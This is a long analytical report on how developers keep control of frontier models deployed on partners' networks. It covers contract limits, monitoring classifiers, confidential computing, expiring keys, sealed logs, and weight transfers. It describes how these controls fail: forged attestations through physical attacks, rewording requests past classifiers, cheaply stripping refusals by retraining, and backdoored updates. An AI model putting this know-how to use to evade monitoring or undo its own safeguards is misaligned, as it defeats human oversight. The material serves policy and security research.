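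OpenAI argued that this protects better than the approach of other developers, which it accused of cutting back their technical safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies. The court record supports a good part of this criticism, though it comes from a competitor. Claude Gov's monitor could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read its output. If OpenAI really can change its classifiers and see what they catch, it has kept something close to API access inside a classified network. Its staff could then notice a rogue employee or an unusual run of requests.

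Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo of 27 February, which The Information published and the district court quoted. He also accused OpenAI and the Department of lying in much of their messaging. His assessment is not neutral, since he wrote it hours after the Department had said it would cut ties with his company. It also predates OpenAI's additions to the agreement.

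There is a technical reason to share some of his doubt. Like training, classifiers on a classified network have to rely on the text of a request, which seldom reveals its purpose. They should be good at catching a request for a nerve agent, but they will be much worse at recognising that an ordinary-looking database search is one of ten thousand that together amount to mass surveillance. Cleared staff who understand the Department's projects could notice that if they have access to enough of the traffic.

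The ban on edge devices helps less than OpenAI suggests. The company says fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device. That is true of a drone that has to work while an enemy jams its radio, but a weapon with a reliable connection could send images to a data centre and act on the reply. The ban therefore rules out only some autonomous weapons, and preventing the rest depends on the classifiers and the contract.

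The contract's wording is weaker than OpenAI's list of forbidden uses. It allows the Department to use the system for all lawful purposes, and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. The original text also ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March OpenAI published stronger language barring the Department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data it has bought. The additions also exclude intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency unless they sign a new agreement. These changes improve the contract, although no classifier can detect whether surveillance is intentional.

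OpenAI also says that the limits will still apply if the law changes, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today. The published clauses support this for the Department's directive on autonomous weapons, which they cite by its date, 25 January 2023. But they cite the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 only by its title, and Congress has amended that act many times. A government lawyer could argue that the clause means the act as amended.

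Outsiders can check very little of this. They can compare OpenAI's claims with the contract clauses it chose to publish, but they cannot see the rest of the contract, the classifiers or the alerts. The announcement says that the architecture lets OpenAI "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It does not say whether the classifiers block requests or only flag them, who reads the flagged requests, or whether OpenAI can shut the system down by itself. If OpenAI's cleared staff found a violation, secrecy law would probably stop them from telling the public. An outside evaluator with the right clearances could inspect the system and publish a short unclassified verdict, which would be worth more than either company's account.

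The agreement is also hard to reconcile with the Department's complaint against Anthropic. Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose and accused the company of seeking a veto. But if OpenAI's description is accurate, the Department accepted a safety system that OpenAI runs and can change at any time, which gives OpenAI far more technical control than Anthropic ever had over Claude Gov. The Department may have cared less about who runs the classifiers than about whether the contract includes the phrase "all lawful purposes".

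### Why partners want the developer out

Secrecy is the simplest reason. An intelligence agency's prompts reveal whom it is watching and what it does not know. Even a report giving only an alert's type and severity could show an outsider when an operation began. Security clearances for the developer's staff reduce this problem. Anthropic obtained Top Secret clearances for its facilities and personnel after 18 months of vetting. But each additional reader might leak what they see, and a developer that holds classified prompts becomes a target for foreign spies.

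Partners also want a model that works when they need it. A ship may lose its connection, or another country's government may order a supplier to cut off foreigners. A static model on the partner's own machines keeps working in both cases, and it continues to behave as it did in testing. But its weaknesses also stay the same, so a jailbreak that works today will work until someone installs a new model or classifier.

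The most contentious reason for running the model inside the partner's systems is freedom from a supplier's veto. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that the Department faces real uncertainty when a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful military uses. Joel Thayer, who wrote the response, had supported the Department in court. His argument has force beyond that case, because voters can remove the officials who direct an army but not the head of an AI company. A commander who plans around a tool also needs to know in advance what it will refuse to do.

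Anthropic answered that the Department makes the military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. One of its two prohibitions was partly about quality, because it did not believe Claude was reliable enough to run lethal weapons without human control. Suppliers commonly refuse to certify their products for uses they consider unsafe. The surveillance prohibition is harder to defend on that ground, because Anthropic was partly concerned that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible, and governments usually expect to settle that kind of question themselves. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier, which would have removed the veto without a lawsuit.

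Some military buyers want to be able to change a model as well as run a sealed copy of it. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes the Department's efforts to obtain the legal rights to modify and upgrade AI systems with or without the original contractor. A partner cannot do this without access to the weights, so buyers who want that independence tend to push negotiations towards handing them over.

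### Control through the next version

The Department first defended its decision by arguing that Anthropic might interfere with a model already in use. In March 2026 Michael told the court it was reasonably likely that the company's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk in new versions. By the summer, government lawyers were writing that the Department's "true concern" was not real-time access but that Anthropic would "poison" an update by training hidden, harmful behaviour into the next model.

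The district court rejected that argument. The Department tests each new version before putting it into use and decides when to do so. It offered no evidence that its tests would miss a deliberate flaw, and it conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other supplier's "black box" model. Lin concluded that the Department had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that the law the Department had used covers covert sabotage by an adversary, not an open disagreement about contract terms.

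The Department's worry is technically more credible than the evidence it offered. If a model carried a backdoor, tests with realistic prompts would probably never include the secret trigger, so a developer that wanted to sabotage a future version might succeed. But the same is true of every developer, and of a spy inside any of them. The risk is therefore a reason to inspect all delivered models better, and offers little basis for choosing which supplier to trust.

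On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached the opposite result, by two votes to one. The federal appeals court was reviewing a separate Department decision made under a different law. The law in Lin's case covers what an "adversary" may do, while this one covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. Before the ruling, the government had stressed this difference, telling the court that Lin's decision did not settle the matter, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

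Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, relied on the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude before delivery. The company trains its models to follow a set of principles, which it calls a constitution, and to refuse certain tasks. The majority noted that such restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. It also thought the dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the Department unsure whether the model would perform as needed. Lin saw the same dispute as a single question that led to no action.

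The two judges in the majority had voiced this concern at the hearing in May. Katsas said that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The majority was right that a supplier can shape a model's behaviour without any access to it after delivery, because the effects of training last for the life of the model and an air gap doesn't remove them. But every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI has said that it will not give the Department models without safety training. If trained refusals can make a product a supply-chain risk, the label could fit any of these developers' models. The trade association CCIA, which had backed Anthropic in the case, objected on similar grounds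 in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warned that the ruling leaves contractors unsure where they stand.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. According to the case summary by Krumins and Ligon (2026), she had sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing, and she disagreed with the majority about the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. That definition matters to any developer with a government partner, because it could be read to cover only hidden sabotage or also safeguards that the developer has openly described.

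On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Frazier (2026) argued in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own words about the threats it had in mind supported a different reading. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. The September ruling stands until the court acts.

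If the ruling stands, developers will have a reason to remove refusals from the models they deliver to governments, and refusals are often the only technical safeguard left once a model is inside a partner's network. A developer could address much of the Department's concern while keeping refusals. It could list in advance the kinds of task a model will refuse, let the partner test the model on its own work before accepting it, and promise not to add restrictions to later versions without notice. The partner would then know what each version would refuse and could reject it before using it where lives were at risk.

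## Keeping control of a model on a partner's hardware

Besides setting limits by contract, a developer can try to enforce them in hardware. The main technique is confidential computing, in which a chip runs a program inside a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. In an on-premises deployment, this hides the weights from the partner whose hardware runs the model.

### From encrypted weights to a running model

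Suppose a bank wants a frontier model in its own data centre. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes much the same procedure as *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs.

The developer encrypts the weights and sends the bank a file that nobody can use without the key. It also supplies the program that will run the model and records the program's fingerprint, a short number calculated from the code. Any change to the code changes the fingerprint. The key stays with a key-release service.

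When the bank starts the machine, the processor loads the program into protected memory and calculates its fingerprint. The service sends a new random number each time it checks the machine. The chips return an attestation, a signed statement containing the random number, the fingerprint and the state of the hardware. Because the number is new, the bank can't replay an old statement. Each GPU (the type of chip that does most of the model's calculations) signs with a private key that the manufacturer fused into it, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

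The service compares the attestation with a list of approved values. It withholds the key if the program has changed, the firmware is unrecognized or a security feature is off. If everything matches, it encrypts the key so that only this program can decrypt it, then sends it. The program then decrypts the weights inside protected memory and starts taking requests.

The developer has to keep the list of approved fingerprints up to date. If someone finds a flaw in an old version of the program whose fingerprint is still on the list, the bank could start that version and use the flaw to get the weights out.

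Control also depends on who hosts the key-release service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a host can bypass the service's rules if only software enforces them. They therefore want the service under the developer's control or inside the protected area. For particularly risky models, they suggest keeping the service offline except when a machine needs the key.

### What each side can see

The bank owns the machine that runs the developer's program, but it cannot read the weights, and the developer cannot read the bank's prompts or the model's answers. If another company runs the machine for the bank, its staff cannot read the weights, prompts or answers either. That company can still switch the machine off or block its network connection, as NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* points out.

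Since the program handles both sides' secrets, each side has to check that it leaks nothing. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that both sides read the source code, build the program separately and compare the results. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, comes close to this arrangement. Its *Security Model* lists Cohere itself among the parties that a customer does not have to trust.

Everyone still has to trust the chip makers. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an IBM study of NVIDIA's protected mode, calls the system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version of the technology, explains that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, but not that the code is correct.

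Confidential computing alone doesn't show the developer how the partner uses the model. It does prevent the partner from retraining the model or removing its refusals, as long as the protection holds. It also lets the developer withhold the key the next time the machine starts, but this is a weak form of revocation. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, so a machine that keeps running may never have to request the key again.

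### Adding expiry, classifiers and logs

The developer can put other controls into the protected program. If the partner removes one, the fingerprint changes and the service withholds the key.

| Control | What it restores | With a connection | On an air-gapped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring key | Revocation, after a delay | Developer refuses the next renewal | Someone carries renewals in, or the model runs until a date set in advance |
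| Sealed classifier | Restriction | Blocks requests; the developer can require updates as a condition of renewal | Blocks requests, but stays the same until the next delivery |
| Sealed log | Sight, but only afterwards | Developer can check that the log is complete once the partner hands it over | Inspectors have to check it on site |

If a key expires without being renewed, the program has to erase the weights, because it has already used the key to decrypt them. The program also needs a clock that the partner cannot turn back. One solution is for the program to send a new random number with each renewal request. The developer signs that number together with the current time, and the program uses a counter inside the chip to count the days until the next renewal.

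On an air-gapped network, a courier could carry the random number out and the signed renewal back in. An intelligence agency may refuse to let even a number out. The agency could take a year's renewals in advance, but the developer could then no longer withhold them.

The program also needs the key again after any restart, such as one caused by a power cut, so an air-gapped partner needs a key-release service inside its own network. Fortanix, a security company, sells hosted and on-premises versions of such a service, and NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* uses its software. But unless an on-premises service also runs inside a protected area, the partner controls it, which is the arrangement Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn against.

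Many partners want long-lasting access rather than a short expiry. *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Google plans to offer Gemini on Google Cloud Dedicated, a service that local companies mostly run for customers in Europe and elsewhere. The local operator can keep the system running for up to 12 months without any connection to Google, and in extreme cases can block Google's updates. Google has not said when Gemini will be available there. The Fable 5 shutdown gives European governments a clear reason to want this independence, but the same feature would let a hostile operator keep using the model for up to a year.

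A sealed classifier runs in the same protected area as the model, because NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires every component that can read prompts or answers to be inside that area. The partner's leaders could not turn the classifier off, and unlike Claude Gov's monitor, it could block requests. Its weights should also be sent encrypted, since the partner can inspect the rest of the program and could otherwise look for gaps in the classifier.

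The main weakness of a sealed classifier is that the developer cannot see people rewording forbidden requests to get past it. The program could lock itself after a set number of blocked requests and stay locked until the developer or an inspector reset it. That would slow such attempts, but false alarms could lock out a security team during an incident.

For a sealed log, the program can link the records so that nobody can change one unnoticed. If rᵢ is record number i and H is the function that calculates fingerprints, the program computes

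hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

and signs the result. If the partner alters record 500, the value h₅₀₀ no longer matches, and neither does any value after it. The partner could still delete the most recent records or destroy the whole log. To expose this, the program can send the latest value of h to the developer with each request for renewal. The value reveals nothing useful about the prompts, but the developer can later tell whether the log it receives is complete.

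The partner can also refuse to hand over the log. A contract can treat refusal as a breach, which would at least give the developer a reason to stop renewing the key. Partners may object to keeping any log. Pattern Labs and Anthropic think a data owner should be able to confirm that the system does not save the owner's prompts for later access, and NVIDIA's design lets the customer decide what to log and how long to keep it. A reasonable compromise would be to record only the exchanges that the sealed classifier flags.

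### Products and prototypes in 2025 and 2026

NVIDIA already sells the basic parts. It offers a protected mode on its last three generations of AI chips, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. On Blackwell, this mode covers up to eight GPUs working together and encrypts the links between them. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says the Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends this to a whole rack. NVIDIA also publishes a reference design for putting developers' best models on customers' hardware without revealing the weights.

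Anthropic's work with Pattern Labs is at an earlier stage. Their June 2025 paper sets out design principles and risks and mentions on-premises deployment as one use, but it doesn't describe a finished system.

Google has gone furthest in selling a frontier model this way. Google Cloud announced in April 2025 that it would bring Gemini to customers' sites on Blackwell systems with confidential computing. Early users of the on-site service included three Singaporean government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI, according to SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* that Google added enterprise search with Gemini to the air-gapped version in October.

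In April 2026 the cloud company Cirrascale began offering Gemini on a single server with eight NVIDIA GPUs, which can run fully disconnected in the customer's building. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) takes most of its details from Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers. The model exists only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. If someone tampers with the protections, the server records a marker and shuts down, and it must be returned to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. To get a new version of the model, the customer either connects the server to Google briefly over a private line or swaps the server for another one.

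Cirrascale could also use the swap to revoke access slowly, by declining to send the next server, but the customer would still have to return the old one. VentureBeat's account doesn't mention a classifier or log that the customer cannot switch off. Driggers said users' inputs disappear by default at the end of a session, although customers can save them. A customer that kept this default would have little evidence against a rogue employee.

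### How much speed the protection costs

Recent measurements mostly show that confidential computing causes only a small slowdown, despite its past reputation for being slow. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, 2025) found that an H100 GPU produced 4–8% less text in protected mode. NVIDIA's tests on its newer B300 chips found a loss of about 1–8%.

In the summer of 2026, two companies that sell confidential computing published measurements of its effect on Blackwell GPUs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, put the performance loss at 1–3% with well-configured software and 30–40% with some standard set-ups. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found that confidential computing added about 1% to the time per fragment of text with adapted software.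 With unadapted software, it added around 30% on a busy machine and over 100% on one with few users.

The gap comes from how often the processor sends commands to the GPU. The GPU calculates at full speed, but every command passes through an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid measured about 3.5 microseconds per command without protection and 15.7 with it. In a simulated step of text generation with about 181 commands, protection made the step 2.4 times slower. When they recorded the commands once and replayed them as a single command, the slowdown fell to 4%.

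Training loses more speed, 10–13% in Asad and Grunseid's tests and 18–32% in Verma and Drean's. This matters less here because a partner only runs a sealed model and doesn't train it. If a partner sets up its software properly, speed is no longer a good reason to refuse the protection. Purely mathematical alternatives are much slower. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* notes that proving cryptographically which model produced an answer slows the model by several orders of magnitude.

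### When the partner has the machine in its hands

Researchers with physical possession of the hardware have defeated these protections on recent Intel and AMD server processors, using equipment that cost less than $1,000 (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*). They could also forge attestations, so that work running without any protection passed NVIDIA's checks. They expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future and say the problem affects nearly all comparable server products.

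A forged attestation defeats every control at once, because the key-release service would send the key to an unprotected machine. Whoever ran that machine could then copy the weights and use them without the expiry check, the classifier or the log.

The chip makers do not dispute the finding. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) notice says its technology is not meant to stop such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no fix for the same reason. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a real fix requires new hardware.

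The AMD guide explains that this position assumes whoever houses the machine will not physically attack it. That is reasonable for a large cloud company, which would lose its customers if it were caught. But in an on-premises deployment, the machine is housed by the partner, from whom the developer wants to protect the weights. VentureBeat's article claims that even physical possession of Cirrascale's server does not give access to the model. Nobody has publicly broken that server, but the research gives good reason to doubt the claim.

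Encrypting the weights is still worthwhile because it is a serious obstacle to people who cannot physically attack the hardware, such as an intruder who breaks in over the network or a rogue employee who never enters the server room. Such people are probably more common than a partner whose leaders decide to steal the model.

Defenders of the technology reply that it was never meant to make theft impossible. Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote an industry group's definition, under which an attack should not be "economically or logically viable". For a frontier model, the equipment clearly costs too little to make an attack unviable. But the attack also takes skill and time with the machine, and a partner caught by the developer could lose access to all future models and face a lawsuit. So the defenders' argument depends mostly on how likely the developer is to detect the theft.

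Attestation may not reveal the theft. The machines that Chuang and colleagues attacked still passed attestation as fully trusted and up to date. The researchers describe two responses: checking that a machine is in a secure location, and releasing keys only to listed chips in such locations. Both would hinder a thief who uses a forged attestation on a machine elsewhere, but they help less when the approved location is the partner's own building. The developer would then need physical evidence, such as tamper-evident seals, cameras or inspections. A bank might agree to these, but an intelligence agency probably would not.

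Many partners would do better to let a third party house the server. Cirrascale, for example, will also keep the disconnected server in its own data centres. *TEE Anchor* notes that physical attacks are harder to mount in tightly guarded data centres. The operator cannot read the partner's prompts, and the developer only has to worry about an operator that has little to gain from stealing the model.

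In a 2024 report cited by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the research organisation RAND calls for models dangerous enough to attract state-backed thieves to run on protected hardware that also resists physical attacks. Intel's and AMD's current server chips do not meet that condition on their own.

### A 30-day key when the partner turns hostile

Suppose an air-gapped partner receives a key that lasts 30 days, and on day 3 its leaders decide to use the model for attacks. If the protections hold, they can keep using it for 27 more days, while the sealed classifier still blocks what it recognises and the log still records what happens. Even if the developer hears of the plan on day 4, it can only refuse to renew the key. On day 30 the program erases the weights from memory.

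If the machine writes 1,000 tokens per second without a break, it produces about 2.3 billion tokens in 27 days. That is enough for roughly 470,000 worked answers of 5,000 tokens each, more than half the number of examples that DeepSeek used to train its smaller copies of R1. The partner keeps those answers after the key expires, along with any exploits the model has written.

A key that expires sooner would leave the partner less time. With a 7-day key, the partner would have four days left, but a courier would have to come every week, and one missed visit would shut down honest users too. A system that can run on its own for 12 months would leave a hostile partner almost the whole year.

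Expiry also limits how long the partner has to attempt a physical attack. After day 30 the partner has only an encrypted file, so if its leaders turn hostile on day 40, the machine holds no readable weights for them to extract. They could keep the file in case the key leaks later, which is one reason to encrypt each partner's copy with a different key.

If the partner extracts the weights on day 3 of a 30-day key, the copy will keep working after the key expires. The developer can still withhold future versions, but only if it learns of the theft. A careful thief would leave the original machine running and request every renewal on time, so the developer would probably renew the key on day 30.

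## What changes when the partner holds the weights

In a weight transfer, the developer agrees to give the partner a set of weights that runs without a key, which a thief would have to extract from a sealed machine. This gives the partner abilities that no other form of access does.

### What a weight holder can do

A security firm might receive a frontier model's weights to look for flaws in its customers' software. The firm can load the weights onto an isolated server and ask the model anything, and no record exists unless the firm keeps one. It can also trivially disable any classifier the developer supplied with the model, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

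The firm can also retrain the model on any data, and the developer sees neither the data nor the result. Casper and colleagues list other changes that can damage a model's safety, including merging it with another model, removing parts of it, and storing the weights at lower precision. Some of these are routine engineering, so a firm that compresses the model to fit on cheaper chips may weaken its refusals without meaning to.

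Copying the weights takes no skill, and every copy works as well as the original. The firm might put a copy in each of its offices, and its backup system might make more, so the developer cannot count them.

The partner can also keep an old version after the developer finds something wrong with it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. People were downloading it more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI could not recall it. A partner that wants to use a known jailbreak can likewise ignore any update that resists it.

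### How cheaply refusals come off

Without classifiers, logs and account checks, refusal training is normally the only technical protection left. Casper and colleagues report that the best methods for training a model to refuse requests or forget a subject have repeatedly failed within dozens of steps of hostile retraining, where a step is one small adjustment to the weights. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

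Many people have already altered the safety training of public models. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) cites an audit that found over 8,600 such altered models. More than half came in a format for ordinary consumer hardware, and together they had tens of millions of downloads.

An honest partner can also weaken refusals by accident, as the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments showed for hosted fine-tuning. The size of the effect depends heavily on the training data. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) retrained Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B on several harmless datasets. After training on general instructions, the model complied with between 33% and 59% of harmful requests, depending on the dataset, the run and the model that judged the answers. It complied with only 0.3% after training on school mathematics. Three runs on the same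 instructions gave 34%, 47% and 59%, so a partner that tests one retrained version learns little about the next.

A simple detector reading the retrained models' internal activity could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, even in the versions that answered the harmful ones. An honest partner could use such a detector to replace some of the lost protection, but a dishonest partner would leave it out.

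### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The best evidence on what determined users can get from weights comes from open-weight models, because anyone can alter them and publish the result. This evidence is useful for judging how easily safeguards can be removed, but less useful for estimating how often a vetted partner would remove them, since a partner is bound by a contract, has a reputation to protect and gives access to far fewer people than a public release does.

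The comparison can also understate the risk from a partner. A security firm may own a large collection of real exploits, and a vaccine company has laboratory records that outsiders could not buy. Both can afford specialists and computing power, and both would start from a stronger model than the public has.

OpenAI ran the most thorough published test of this kind before it released gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as they could, whereas developers had usually measured how often the released version of an open-weight model refused harmful requests. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and perhaps millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

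The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general scientific ability. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it extra practice at finding errors in laboratory procedures, its weakest skill. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

In biology, the retraining made a large difference. The released version scored zero on a set of long written questions about biological threats because it refused them all, while the retrained version beat the experts' baseline. It was still worse than experts at finding errors in procedures. Wallace and colleagues also compared it with a version of OpenAI's o3 that did not refuse, and it scored one point higher on one of their four biology tests and lower on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit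 that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3–5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528, an open-weight model, with a browser.

The cybersecurity training made little difference. The model's scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly, mishandling its tools and giving up too early.

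That result is weak evidence about a restricted frontier model. Claude Mythos Preview could already find and exploit serious flaws in real software, so a hostile partner holding its weights would not need to teach it hacking and would only have to remove its refusals.

Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the most capable in biology, but usually by a small margin. The researchers had not retrained the other three, so the real gap was probably smaller. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities already available but would not significantly advance them.

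The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the retrained model stayed below "High" capability in both fields. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI then released the weights.

OpenAI was judging its own product, but it asked outsiders to examine the method. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI counted nine of them as adopted. METR was satisfied with the response to five of its six most urgent recommendations. The sixth asked for clear criteria for "High". OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology, but did not share them. Outsiders therefore know that gpt-oss scored close to o3 or below it, but not how far either model was from the "High" threshold.

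The study also did not cover the attacker most like a partner. METR notes that nobody asked it to consider someone with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. Its example is a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then publishes the new weights. A developer that gives weights to a biology company would have to test for that scenario.

### What later releases have shown

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example of testing deliberately altered versions of a model. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded language model families released in 2025 and found such tests only for gpt-oss. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends treating these tests as a necessary step before any open-weight release.

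*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a Swiss open model, describes a simpler version of OpenAI's method. The developers removed refusals from each candidate model and tested for dangerous abilities with and without them. They also gave early access to a security company and two Swiss government bodies, including the Spiez Laboratory, which works on chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Removing refusals takes fewer resources, but it does not show what abilities a partner could add with its own data.

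Some open-weight models will help with attacks without any retraining. In July 2026, shortly before the planned release of the weights of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, British and American government testers found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from writing exploits or attacking simulated networks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

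The simulated network had no active defenders, and the testers stress that the results are preliminary. They also describe no hostile retraining, so Kimi K3's weights may be capable of more. Even so, a year earlier gpt-oss could not complete any of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. The comparison is rough because the networks were different, but OpenAI's reassuring result clearly became outdated quickly as a guide to what open weights can do.

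### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

A developer can try to limit a model's dangerous knowledge, so that someone who removes its refusals gains little. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without text about dual-use biology.

Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list linked to biological threats, which made up about 8% of the main training data. The stricter version removed all flagged documents. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the documents flagged in the data for the last phase of training and restored some of them. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects, and no better than chance on some tests of hazardous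 biology.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on text of the kind they had removed. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with defences added after training. O'Brien and colleagues do not claim this is a lot in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands.

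They think the data would be harder to get. The harmless stand-in dataset they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to create, and dangerous material would take more expertise. That would slow down a rogue employee at a bank, but it might not slow down someone at a vaccine company, whose own files could contain what the filter removed.

Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. The filtered models answered questions about hazardous biology well when given a scientific abstract containing the answer. A defence called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, reduced this problem, but none of the defences worked against retraining combined with supplied text. The added risk is limited because someone who can find the right text already has much of what they need, though the model could still help them understand it.

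How thoroughly a developer filters the training data also matters. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect when they compared it with o4-mini, whose data had not been reduced in this way. A model probably learns a subject almost as well from half the documents. O'Brien's team removed nearly all the documents on their target subject, but their models were much smaller, and they tested them mainly with multiple-choice questions.

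Developers may be able to do more than filter the training data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text, which stood in for dangerous material, and also pushed the model away from the subject at intervals during its original training. With a model of 1 billion weights, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to restore the lost ability as with filtering alone. That is a large improvement, but retraining that would have cost tens of dollars would still cost only hundreds or perhaps a few thousand, which a company could easily afford.

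*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reviews similar work in biology. In one experiment with language models of up to 1.8 billion weights, filtering suppressed the unwanted subject more in the larger models, which is encouraging for frontier developers. But other researchers improved some of the dual-use abilities of Evo 2, a model of genomes, by retraining it on viral genomes that its developers had left out of the training data.

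Filtering dangerous subjects out of the training data suits partners that do not need them, such as a bank with no use for virology. It is harder to apply for a security firm, which needs a model with knowledge of how attacks work. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defence. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that developers of closed models could give the public a filtered version and trusted users a fully capable one. If those trusted users received weights, the developer would lose control of the riskier version. The developer could instead filter the data to suit each partner's work, but training a separate frontier model for every partner would be far too expensive.

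Practice lags behind the research in at least one recent case. The developers of Beam, an open-weight model, removed personal data and sexual content from the training text, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves filtering tailored to individual harms for future work.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Another approach is to train a model in a way that slows later attempts to retrain it. For example, a developer can simulate hostile retraining and reward the model for keeping its safe behaviour. Researchers who propose these methods often report that a model resists thousands of harmful examples or more. Casper and colleagues report that when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred retraining steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the same figure.

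*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that several defences built to resist retraining fail against simple attacks. One reason is that designers prepare for a particular attack and the attacker chooses another. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to make claims about such defences comparable by running nine kinds of tampering against 21 open-weight models. *Decoy Direction Optimization* describes its defence as a way to make attacks take more effort, and that description fits the whole field so far.

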